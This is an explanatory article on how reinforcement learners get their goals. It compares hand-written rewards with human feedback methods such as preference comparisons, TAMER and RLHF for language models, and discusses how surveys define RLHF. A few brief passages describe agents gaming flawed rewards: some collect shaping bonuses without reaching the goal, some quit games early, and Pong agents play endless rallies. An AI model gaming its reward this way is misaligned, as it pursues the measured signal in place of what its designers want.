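# What counts as human feedback, and what counts as a hand-specified objective, in reinforcement learning

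## How a reinforcement learner gets its goal, and where people enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. In the older and still common approach, before training starts, a designer writes a formula or short program that computes the reward. This is a hand-specified objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge what the system does, and the reward comes from their judgements. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022.

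Human feedback and hand-specified objectives are easy to tell apart in extreme cases. But a designer who adds a bonus to speed up learning, or who decides which quantities a robot measures, is also telling a machine what to do, and researchers disagree about whether to call that human feedback.

### The learner and its reward

If a robot carries coffee from a kitchen to a desk, its control software is the agent, and the floor, the cup and the desk are part of the environment. At each step the agent observes a state (for example, the robot's position and the angle of the cup) and picks an action, such as rolling forward. It picks according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in every state. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function gives a number $r_t$ for that step.

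Training aims at the total over a whole attempt, which the field calls the return:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the attempt and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A delivery at step 20 gives a return of $0.99^{20}$, about 0.82, and one at step 60 gives about 0.55. So training favours the quicker trip, although nobody specified a reward for speed.

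The policy and the environment both involve chance, so the goal is to maximise the expected return, the average of $G$ over many attempts. An untrained policy is close to random. The learning algorithm runs repeated attempts and shifts probability towards actions that lead to high returns. The reward is its only information about what the designer wants. If the reward function gives 1 for any cup on the desk, an empty cup gets the same reward as a full one.

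### Six ways to tell the robot something

The simplest reward a person can write for delivering a cup to a desk is 1 when the cup arrives and 0 at every other step. *RDA* (2026), a paper on getting language models to design rewards, uses a reward of this kind as its lower baseline. Such a reward is hard to learn from because a robot that moves at random almost never gets a cup onto a desk. Nearly all its early attempts earn the same return, zero, so the algorithm has no basis for favouring one over another.

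Designers therefore often add a bonus for each step that brings the robot nearer the desk, a technique called reward shaping. The hand-crafted rewards used as the stronger baseline in *RDA* typically combine such distance terms with a bonus for success. The progress bonus is meant to speed up learning, but some bonuses also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

Someone also has to choose the measured features. A designer might settle on distance, tilt and speed, and write

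$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{distance} + w_2 \cdot \text{tilt} + w_3 \cdot \text{speed}$$

with negative weights wherever less is better. If no sensor reports temperature, no choice of weights will penalise cold coffee. Often the thing a person wants has no direct measurement at all. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, discuss a driving task in which one objective is to have few collisions, and the quantity they propose to measure in its place is peak acceleration or jerk.

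A person can also press "good" or "bad" while the robot moves. Two early methods, TAMER (2009) and COACH (2017), learn from such signals but interpret them differently. As Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, TAMER treats a press as a sample of the action's long-run value, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. COACH treats it as a sample of how much better the action was than the current policy's usual choice. Under COACH, a clumsy robot that moves a metre without spilling would earn a "good", while a competent one might earn no press.

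A person can also watch two clips of the robot and pick the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used clips of one to two seconds and let the person call the two equally good or decline to compare them. They preferred comparisons to scores out of ten because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them.

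Finally, the person can show the robot the route, for instance by steering it from kitchen to desk by remote control. Inverse reinforcement learning then searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstration. But several different rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A person who steers the robot along the wall might want to spare the carpet, or might choose that route only because it is shorter. This method also needs somebody who can demonstrate the task, which Christiano and colleagues point out is hard when the robot has many joints and a body unlike ours.

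*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists hand-written rewards, inverse reinforcement learning and human preferences among the sources of reward that roboticists used before large pretrained models.

### How comparisons become a reward model

Comparing clips is the most complicated of the six to implement, because a choice between two clips still has to be turned into a reward. A person also can't score every step, since a deep reinforcement learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Researchers therefore fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts people's judgements, and use it to score everything that nobody watched. Christiano and colleagues trained agents this way with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

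The link between rewards and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip $A$. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently predicts a reward of 2 for a clip in which the robot glides and 1 for a clip in which it lurches. The predicted chance that the person picks the glide is then $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, which is about 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. A difference of 3 between the rewards would give 95%, and equal rewards would give 50%.

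Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* by assuming that a person perceives the reward of each option plus some random error, and picks the option with the larger total. They also assume that the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, which uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

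The formula assumes that only the difference between two rewards matters. Rewards of 101 and 100 imply the same 73%, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, and Zeng and colleagues note that in general no unique reward function fits the data best. A more worrying assumption is that preferences never run in a circle, which follows from giving each clip a single score. People sometimes prefer the fast trip to the steady one, the steady one to the quiet one, and the quiet one to the fast one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, conclude that both assumptions are violated in practice. Most work uses the formula anyway, as a serviceable approximation.

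Fitting the model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The usual penalty for each comparison is $-\log P$ of the observed choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the glide and 1.31 if they pick the lurch. In the second case, fitting moves the two predicted rewards closer together or reverses their order. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. That assumption lowers the 73% to about 71% and limits how far any single odd answer can move the rewards.

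### The loop

With the reward model in hand, the rest is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard algorithm trains its policy to maximise the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from what the agent has just done and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model learns from all the comparisons collected so far.

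To choose which pairs of clips people would compare, the researchers trained several reward models at once and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This rule was crude, and on some tasks it made performance worse. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behavior for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

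Running the processes together mattered. When the researchers gathered labels only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the agent moved on to behaviour that the early labels did not cover. In the video game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless rallies. The coffee robot would face the same risk if people judged only its clumsy first hour.

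Language models brought a simplified version, which is what most people now mean by RLHF. As Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect people's comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model, and then train the language model against that reward model. A whole answer counts as one action and gets one reward, so there is usually no discounting. Because the language model starts out competent, developers also charge it for drifting away from its starting point:

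$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $r_\theta$ the reward model. The second term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training method ChatGPT followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

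### The form of a reward and its source

Descriptions of RLHF tend to conflate the form of the reward with the source of its content. The reward can be a program that somebody can read or a learned model whose content is in the weights of a neural network. That content can come from a designer who fixed it in advance or from people who judged behaviour. In Lambert's table of differences between standard reinforcement learning and RLHF, the reward changes from an environment's reward function to a learned model, which is mostly a difference in form. Kaufmann and colleagues focus on the source, writing that the objective in RLHF is "defined and iteratively refined by the human in the loop" rather than specified ahead of time.

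For a delivery reward on one side and a reward model fitted to people's comparisons on the other, the two questions give matching answers. They don't have to:

| | A designer fixes the content in advance | People judging behaviour supply content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program | Delivery reward, progress bonus | Written formula with weights fitted to people's preferences |
| Learned model | Reward model fitted to choices that a written score generated | Reward model fitted to people's choices |

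Shi and Knox use a written formula with fitted weights. Their reward is a weighted sum, like the one for distance, tilt and speed. The designer decides which terms to include, and somebody else's answers to a series of questions about hypothetical outcomes determine the weights. For the coffee robot, one question might be whether a trip ten seconds shorter is worth five more degrees of tilt. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the method chooses questions that split the remaining possibilities near the middle. An engineer who found the resulting line of arithmetic in the robot's code would take it for the designer's work, although the weights came from another person's preferences.

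Sometimes a language model, rather than a person, writes the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that generate candidate reward functions in Python this way, train a policy on each, and revise the best. In one run of Eureka, one of these systems, the language model wrote eight candidates for the task of pressing a button with a robot arm, and the resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Eureka keeps the candidate with the best benchmark score, whereas a similar system, REvolve, selects candidates using the preferences of people who have looked at the resulting behaviour.

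Conversely, a system can have a learned reward model without any human feedback. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge in their experiments with a program that always chose the clip with the higher built-in task score. The reward model was still a neural network trained in the same loop, but no person judged the clips, and the choices all came from a formula a designer had already written. On the simulated robots, training with 1,400 of these synthetic choices worked slightly better than training on the score itself.

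Even "source" can mean more than one thing. Yu and colleagues sort rewards by source, and they class both hand-written formulas and learned human preferences as human-provided, separate from rewards that AI models generate. This grouping is reasonable, but it puts the delivery reward and the comparison of clips in the same category.

The choice of label matters in practice because it helps an engineer know where to look when the goal is wrong. Suppose the robot arrives promptly but has spilled half the coffee on the floor. If a designer wrote the reward, an engineer can read it, find that nothing in it penalises spilling, and add a term. If the reward was learned from comparisons, there is no line to edit, so the engineer has to find out whether any two-second clip showed the spill, what instructions the judges had, and whether the robot has since picked up habits that no judge saw. With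 a formula like Shi and Knox's, the engineer may have to check both the formula and the comparisons, and if the formula has no term for tilt, more comparisons won't add one.

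## The strict view: feedback must be the only source of the goal

One way to decide whose goal an agent is pursuing is to check whether anything besides human feedback went into it. Kaufmann and colleagues use roughly this rule to choose papers for their survey of RLHF. They include methods where "human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective", and exclude reward shaping, feature engineering and any other human guidance that supplements an objective the agent already has. The rule was already in the survey's first version, from December 2023. The abstract changed somewhat for the journal version of July 2025, but it still opens with a contrast between human feedback and "an engineered reward function".

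The rule has a simple formal version. Researchers usually write a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, a list of six ingredients:

$$(S, A, P, R, d_0, \gamma)$$

A reinforcement learning problem is usually defined by its states, the actions, the rule by which actions change the state, the reward function $R$, the distribution of starting states and the discount factor. In the strict version of RLHF, $R$ is missing. Instead, the agent can send a person queries, such as which of two clips is better, and get back labels, such as "the left one". Whatever the agent learns about $R$ has to come from these labels.

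Suppose somebody presses "good" whenever the coffee robot turns towards the desk. If the robot also earns a reward of 1 for each delivery, that reward already sets the goal, and the presses are supplementary guidance. If an engineer removes the delivery reward, the presses become the robot's only information about its task. Under the strict view, whether the presses count as human feedback therefore depends on the rest of the training setup as well as on what the person does.

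### The four criteria

The survey lists four criteria: "human defined", reward modelling, interactive and online feedback, and scalable and asynchronous feedback. The first requires feedback to be the only source of the goal.

The reward modelling criterion requires a method to fit a reward model to people's feedback and then train a policy against it, which excludes methods that adjust the policy directly. The reasons for this requirement are mostly practical. Developers can fit a reward model with ordinary supervised learning, test it on its own, and use it to score episodes that nobody labelled. This criterion is now the most dated. In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues described direct methods as rare, though they noted a trend towards them in language models.

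The case for making feedback the only source of the goal rests on the problems with engineered rewards. When designers shape a sparse reward, they tend to reward behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself. Some agents collect the intermediate rewards and never reach the goal, and others quit a game early to avoid losing points. If human feedback is attractive because nobody has to write such a reward, a method that adds feedback to a written reward still has the problem. The survey doesn't make the argument in this form, but without it the criterion would be little more than a convenience.

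Feedback must also be interactive and online, meaning that people respond to the agent while it is learning. This excludes imitation learning, learning from demonstrations and pure inverse reinforcement learning. Demonstrations are ambiguous and require somebody who can do the task well. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, agents trained on them also struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and people often demonstrate something other than what they would want a machine to do. Inverse reinforcement learning does qualify if people then correct the reward it infers.

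Finally, the agent must be able to keep learning when the person is absent. Christiano and colleagues explain that they did not build on methods such as COACH because an agent using them learns only during episodes in which a trainer gives feedback, and an Atari game can take thousands of hours of play to learn. Under this criterion, a button press qualifies if it becomes a training example for a reward model that scores later behaviour, but not if it serves directly as the reward for the step the robot has just taken.

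Only one of the four criteria is about where the goal comes from, and a method can meet it while failing another. For example, Wirth and colleagues (2017) surveyed preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people compare behaviours and give no numerical scores. Most of the methods in that survey learn a policy without fitting a reward model, so they fail the reward-modelling criterion. But there is no reward function in this setting, so people's preferences are the only source of the goal. Kaufmann and colleagues call the survey a direct precursor of their own, which admits more kinds of feedback, such as ratings, corrections and comments, but focuses more narrowly on reward models.

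### Applying the criteria to earlier surveys

Kaufmann and colleagues also use the criteria to compare twelve earlier surveys on neighbouring topics. In a table, they mark each criterion as a survey's main focus, partly addressed or not covered. A survey of human advice, for instance, partly addresses three of the four criteria.

Their comments on the surveys are more informative than the marks. They treat RLHF as a part of interactive reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn while interacting with people. They count it as RLHF only when a person's feedback defines the objective, not when the person just steers exploration or speeds up learning. For this reason, they place a 2021 survey of "assisted" reinforcement learning by Bignold and colleagues outside RLHF. Advice can alter the reward in that setting, but there is normally a reward function from the start.

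The sorting works less well for Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, who wrote for researchers in human-computer interaction. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, that survey has a particular focus on defining rewards through human feedback, with no reward from the environment. Its own text and table suggest otherwise. In what Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call arguably the most common version of reward shaping, the user adds extra rewards to the environment's reward function:

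$$R' = R + F$$

Here $R$ is the environment's reward and $F$ is the addition. They cite just three papers in which human feedback is the only source of reward. Their table of selected works has eight entries under "reward function", at least two of which combine human feedback with an environment reward. The rest of the table covers methods that change the policy, the exploration or the value estimates, but not the reward.

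The same table lists a study of Atari games and simulated robots under reward shaping. The description fits Christiano and colleagues' paper, where the agent had no environment reward to shape. The entry still makes sense because Arzate Cruz and Igarashi use "reward shaping" for the whole process of evaluating and revising a reward. But the strict rule depends on whether $R$ is present, whatever the method is called, and a reader who applied it by excluding everything labeled "reward shaping" would lose the strict view's best example.

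### Learning with the score hidden

Christiano and colleagues tried to ensure that the agent could learn about the goal only from feedback. In the standard version of several simulated robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn from this something about what to avoid. The researchers replaced these endings with a penalty in the hidden task score, so that the agent had to learn about falling from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of a game, and covered the on-screen score with a black box. In Enduro, a driving game, they also covered the speedometer.

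The agent never saw the built-in score, but the researchers did, so they could measure how much of the goal people's comparisons had conveyed.

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Mostly close to training on the built-in score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but often short of training on the score |
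| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg (Half-Cheetah robot) | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for a substantial part of each attempt |

On the robot tasks, human comparisons were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as comparisons generated from the built-in score. On many of the Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as a set of generated comparisons 40% smaller. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each human result on the benchmark tasks comes from a single run, so the differences between individual tasks don't deserve much weight.

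Agents occasionally learned better from human feedback than from the score. In Enduro, an untrained driver rarely overtakes anyone by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from. The human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their feedback outperformed the same kind of algorithm trained on the score. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked better than generated ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Christiano and colleagues describe both as cases of people shaping the reward. This is a problem for a rule that excludes shaping, because the agent's only source of information was feedback that contained both the goal and some help in reaching it, and nobody separated the two.

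The backflip is the most famous result, because there was no built-in score for it. DeepMind (2017) slightly overstated the result when it announced that the method removes the need for a person to specify a goal in advance. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post about the same work, mentions that the researchers also wrote a backflip reward by hand. This took them two hours and worked, although the flip looked a lot less elegant than the one from feedback. So the backflip is good evidence that comparisons can be quicker and give a nicer result, but weaker evidence that they can reach goals nobody could write down.

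Contractors also worked from written instructions. For the one-legged robot's ordinary task, they were told to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to use height as the tiebreaker. These instructions are close to a reward function written in English. The backflip and the other new behaviours fit the strict view better in this respect, because the researchers judged those clips themselves and didn't need to explain the goal to anyone.

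Relying on feedback alone can also require many annotations. *CueLearner* (2025), a robotics paper, gives this as the main drawback of methods that assume no environment reward and learn one from human input. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. That is cheap for a video game, but labeling can cost more for a robot that people have to watch in a real building.

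### A looser rule for robots that work beside people

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had to decide what counts as RLHF for robots that share a workspace with people. They searched the Scopus database for papers from 2020 to 2025 that matched three groups of terms:

- "robot" or "cobot" (a robot built to work with people)
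- a phrase such as "human in the loop", "human feedback", "user reward" or "human preference"
- "reinforcement learning", "preference learning" or an abbreviation

The search returned 199 records, and the review included 20 publications. People had to take part directly in the robot's learning, beyond the initial development of the algorithm, so designing the reward model was not enough. Studies also had to involve real participants and measure both the person's effect on the robot and the robot's effect on the person. Because of these requirements, the final 20 are a poor guide to how common RLHF is in robotics.

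Like the only-source criterion, this rule excludes cases where an engineer writes a reward and has no further involvement, but it allows a written reward to be used alongside human feedback. In several of the included studies, the robot first learned its task in simulation, and people's feedback then adjusted the result. Coroiu and colleagues conclude that human feedback alone cannot directly produce the performance developers want. They also count demonstrations as feedback, though the interactive criterion would mostly exclude them. If they are right about the need for pre-training, the strict rule excludes much of roboticists' work with real people.

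The same paper includes an experiment on when to ask for feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates while a robot fetched and carried, and they rated with a thumbs up or down whether it kept a sufficient distance from others. Some could open the rating panel whenever they liked, while the others were prompted after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt. Prompted participants gave more ratings, about nine each compared with five, and 93% of their ratings were positive, compared with 78% for the other group. But the voluntary ratings matched much more closely how safe people said they had felt.

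No robot learned from these ratings, and Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts appeared just as the robot had completed a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood. The result is still a problem for the strict view if "only source" means that designers have no influence on the goal. The designers chose the question and when to ask it, and the timing seems to have changed what the feedback conveyed.

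### Hard cases from within the survey

Kaufmann and colleagues include several kinds of feedback that fit the only-source criterion poorly. One is the proxy reward, a partial or inaccurate reward function that a person writes to convey something about the task. They accept it as feedback if the person gives it interactively, after observing some behaviour, to fill holes in the initial description. If an engineer writes a penalty for tilting the cup before training starts, that is a hand-specified objective. If the engineer instead adds the identical penalty after watching the robot spill coffee, it could count as feedback. The second engineer knows something about how the robot behaves, which is a reason to treat the two cases differently, but the robot gets the same penalty in both.

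A study by Xiao and colleagues (2020) is harder to fit in. People gave yes-or-no verdicts on individual actions, and the system used these to learn a shaping reward that it added to the environment's reward. This is $R + F$ with a learned $F$, which the criterion appears to exclude explicitly. The survey includes the study as an example of critique, with the remark that the same technique could work without the environment reward. That may be true, but one could say the same of many learned shaping rewards, since an engineer can always remove $R$ and test the result. If that is enough for inclusion, the criterion excludes very little.

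Emergency stops can meet the strict criterion. When somebody presses the stop button, the agent learns that something was wrong but not what to do instead, so the survey classes stops as supplementary feedback, for use alongside a richer kind such as comparisons. The criterion excludes guidance that supplements a given objective, but these stops supplement other feedback, so the goal still comes entirely from people. If a robot already had a hand-specified reward for deliveries, stops would not meet the criterion.

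When the existing features no longer explain people's feedback, a person can use feature traces to help the system learn a new one. Bobu and colleagues (2022) had people demonstrate movements along which some quantity steadily rises or falls, such as the distance between the robot and a sensitive object. For the coffee robot, a person might guide the cup slowly away from a laptop. The system learns a function that tracks the quantity, and further feedback determines how much the quantity matters. This is feature engineering done by guiding the robot instead of writing code. An engineer who noticed the same gap and programmed "distance to laptop" would be doing the excluded kind of feature engineering, for the same purpose and possibly with the same result.

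The oddest case is reward code that a language model writes and then revises in response to a person's comments on the resulting behaviour. Eureka and Text2Reward, another system from 2024, can both work this way. The survey treats this as feedback in natural language. The comments are feedback, but somebody who says "it leans too far forward" has not said how to measure leaning, how heavily to penalise it or what else the reward should contain. The language model fills in the rest. When Eureka runs without a person, the standard of success comes from whoever wrote the benchmark.

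Apart from Xiao and colleagues' study, which keeps a full environment reward, these cases are in the survey mostly because of when the human input arrives. Somebody watches the agent and responds, and the response changes what earns reward. Whether the response alone determines the reward seems to matter much less in practice than the stated criterion suggests.

### A focus or a definition

Kaufmann and colleagues could reasonably reply that the criteria describe their survey's focus and were never meant to define RLHF. Much of their text supports this. They present the criteria as a guide to selecting papers, say elsewhere that RLHF covers approaches in which human feedback "is used to define the objective", and admit that the field has no agreed definitions. The reply is plainly correct for the reward-modelling criterion, because they describe direct policy optimisation as a way of doing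 RLHF and then leave most of it out of the survey.

Explaining the only-source criterion as the survey's choice of focus is about half right. The survey contrasts RLHF with assisted reinforcement learning, where outside information "does not define the task but only helps the agent in achieving it". That contrast is a claim about what RLHF is, so the choice of focus can't fully account for it. But the claim is weaker than the criterion, because feedback can help to define a task without being the only thing that defines it.

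The difference matters for methods that mix the two sources. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent maximises

$$R_{\text{env}} + \lambda_H \hat{R}^H$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the task reward, $\hat{R}^H$ is a reward model trained on human feedback, and $\lambda_H$ is a weight. The experiments test whether the sum brings behaviour closer to people's preferences than the task reward does alone.

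Suppose the coffee robot can deliver at step 20 by squeezing past people, for a return of 0.82, or at step 60 by taking a clear route, for 0.55. Suppose also that the reward model subtracts 0.3 in total for the squeezing, before weighting. With a weight of 0.5, squeezing past people still has the higher return, 0.67 to 0.55. With a weight of 2, its return drops to 0.22, so the robot takes the clear route. The strict rule excludes both cases because the delivery reward is present in both. Yet with the larger weight, people's feedback has changed which behaviour is best, and it would be strange to say that it only helps the robot pursue a goal it was already given.

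Read literally, the rule would also exclude the standard RLHF method for training language models. That method penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, and the penalty affects which answers score highest even though it doesn't come from the reward model. Treating the penalty as a technical safeguard and not part of the goal would require explaining which additions to a reward count as safeguards. Kaufmann and colleagues clearly don't intend this exclusion, since they cite language models as RLHF's most impressive success.

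Requiring feedback to be the only source of the goal is a poor condition for defining RLHF, but a good one for an experiment. Because Christiano and colleagues hid all other information about the goal, they could tell how much of the goal had come from people. This is much harder to determine with a mixed reward. A definition without the "only" requirement must either distinguish feedback that sets a goal from feedback that helps an agent reach one, or count both.

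## The broad view: any human signal during training counts

Researchers who study interactive reinforcement learning mostly count anything a person tells an agent to help it learn as human feedback. The agent often gets a reward from its environment as well. For example, a person who presses "good" when a coffee-delivery robot turns towards the desk has given it feedback, whether or not the robot also gets a reward for delivering the coffee.

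Much of this work started from a different problem than RLHF did. Researchers often had a usable reward and wanted agents to learn from it faster, or they wanted to let people who can't program teach a machine. Neither aim requires deciding whose signal defines the task.

### What the surveys include

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, define advice as any teaching signal that a person can communicate "without executing the task". This excludes demonstrations but includes nearly everything else: praise and criticism, corrections, suggestions for the next action, comparisons of the kind Christiano and colleagues collected, and rules that somebody writes before training begins. One of their examples is a card-playing program from 1981, whose teachers supplied concepts, rules and heuristics as expressions in the programming language Lisp.

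Under this broad view, some advice is hand-written code, such as a rule about which action to take. A hand-written reward function, which scores outcomes, does not count as advice, because a learner that has one can evaluate itself without a supervisor and is therefore considered autonomous.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi searched for work with a "human-in-the-loop" in robotics, human-computer interaction and game AI, published between 2010 and 2019. They count demonstrations and seem to count programming too, since one entry in their table of selected works lists "coding" as the form of interaction and a "heuristic function" as the feedback. In that entry a programmer shapes the reward, which Kaufmann and colleagues' rule excludes.

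Bignold and colleagues' survey of assisted reinforcement learning, which the only-source criterion leaves out, also belongs to this tradition.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff and colleagues make the broadest claim, that all reinforcement learning is fundamentally a human-in-the-loop activity, even when the finished agent works alone. They identify four phases that involve people: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. The broad claim is hard to dispute, since people built every agent. But if every system has a human in the loop, the phrase doesn't distinguish human feedback from a hand-specified objective. Retzlaff and colleagues don't need that distinction, because they are arguing that agents should be easier for people to understand.

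Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers from 2008 to 2024. They searched for phrases such as "interactive reinforcement learning" and "agent machine teaching", and deliberately did not limit the survey to papers that learn a reward model. They derived nine dimensions for classifying feedback and seven measures of its quality, which concern the person, the interface or the model.

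Metz and colleagues used the broad view to collect papers, but their formal description is close to the strict view. They assume that the agent has no access to the true reward and must estimate it from what people tell it. That makes sense for a paper meant to help people design RLHF systems, but it leaves no obvious place for a hint given to an agent that already has a good reward.

### TAMER: training with two keys

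TAMER is a good test case because its agent learns only from a trainer's button presses, which satisfies both the only-source criterion and the broad definitions. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) withheld the environment's reward to give the trainer full control over what the agent learned.

The trainer watches the agent on a screen and has one key for approval and one for disapproval. The agent uses these key presses to fit a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$, which predicts how the trainer would respond to action $a$ in state $s$. At each step, it takes the action with the highest predicted response. After a press, it adjusts the model to reduce the error between the predicted and actual signal. Without a press, it leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

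A TAMER agent treats each press as a label on what it just did, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner would try to maximise the total of future presses. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences before judging it. Learning from the presses is therefore closer to learning from labelled examples than to trial and error.

It is hard to know which action a trainer's press refers to. In Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, faster than people can respond. Knox and Stone assumed that a press comes 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the action it refers to, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets none of the credit, the step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5%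 each.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car. For each task, at least a quarter of the trainers did not know how to program. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes for the real experiment.

People's feedback helped the Tetris agents learn quickly, but their performance levelled off far below that of the best autonomous methods. By their third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. An autonomous learner that Knox and Stone used for comparison cleared 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. The best autonomous methods learned nothing in their first 500 games, but after thousands of games they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game.

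On Mountain Car, Knox and Stone compared TAMER with two versions of Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. TAMER agents consistently beat the version tuned for 3 attempts. They beat the other version for the first five attempts, then did about as well as it did. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the fifteen with one.

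Knox and Stone, however, chose the trainers' goal. They told them to train for the highest environmental reward, which they had hidden from the agent. A hand-specified score still set the task, but it reached the agent through people, much as Christiano and colleagues' written instructions reached their agent through contractors.

### Four places to put the same feedback

TAMER+RL restores the environment reward that TAMER leaves out. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) used a trainer's feedback together with this reward, which the agent receives later. The trainer's button presses therefore no longer count as human feedback under the strict view, but they still do under the broad view.

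Knox and Stone tried eight ways of combining the two signals. Najar and Chetouani sort these and other methods by where the human signal enters the learning process. A typical agent uses rewards to estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It derives a policy from those values, and the policy then produces a decision. A person can intervene at each of these points:

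| Entry point | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | $R' = R + \beta\hat{H}$ | The agent learns from a changed reward |
| Value function | $Q' = Q + \beta\hat{H}$ | Feedback raises or lowers the estimate for one action |
| Policy | Choose the action with the highest $Q + \beta\hat{H}$, but leave $Q$ as it is | Feedback changes how the agent picks actions |
| Single decision | Carry out a mixture of the agent's action and the person's | The agent learns from the result |

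The weight $\beta$ sets how much the feedback counts, and in TAMER+RL it shrinks over time. The coffee robot's values are 0.82 for squeezing past people and 0.55 for the clear route. Adding $\beta$ times a score of −0.3 for squeezing makes the robot take the clear route while $\beta$ is above 0.9, but it goes back to squeezing past once $\beta$ drops below that.

If the −0.3 enters the reward instead, it also affects earlier choices, because the robot learns to predict the penalty when it turns into the crowded corridor, several steps before it meets anyone. With the policy version, called action biasing, the robot's stored estimates reflect only the environment's reward, so a designer can remove the feedback without retraining.

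At the level of a single decision, a person might restrict the robot to a few sensible actions. Or the system can blend the two choices, as in a method by Rosenstein and colleagues that Najar and Chetouani describe:

$$a = k\,a_{\text{agent}} + (1-k)\,a_{\text{person}}$$

With $k = 0.5$, a robot that would turn 10 degrees left on its own turns 10 degrees right if its supervisor says to turn 30 degrees right. The robot then learns from the reward whether the turn was good, including when the supervisor was wrong.

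*CueLearner* steers exploration in a similar way. A person gives directions such as "more to the left", and a model trained on these directions then takes over. The model corrects the agent's actions in every second attempt and stops after a set number of attempts. On a simulated billiards task with 500 to 1,000 labels, this cut the training needed by about a third. Matching that speed-up with plain good-or-bad feedback took five times as many labels. A program supplied the labels for this comparison, although a final test on a real walking robot used labels from a person.

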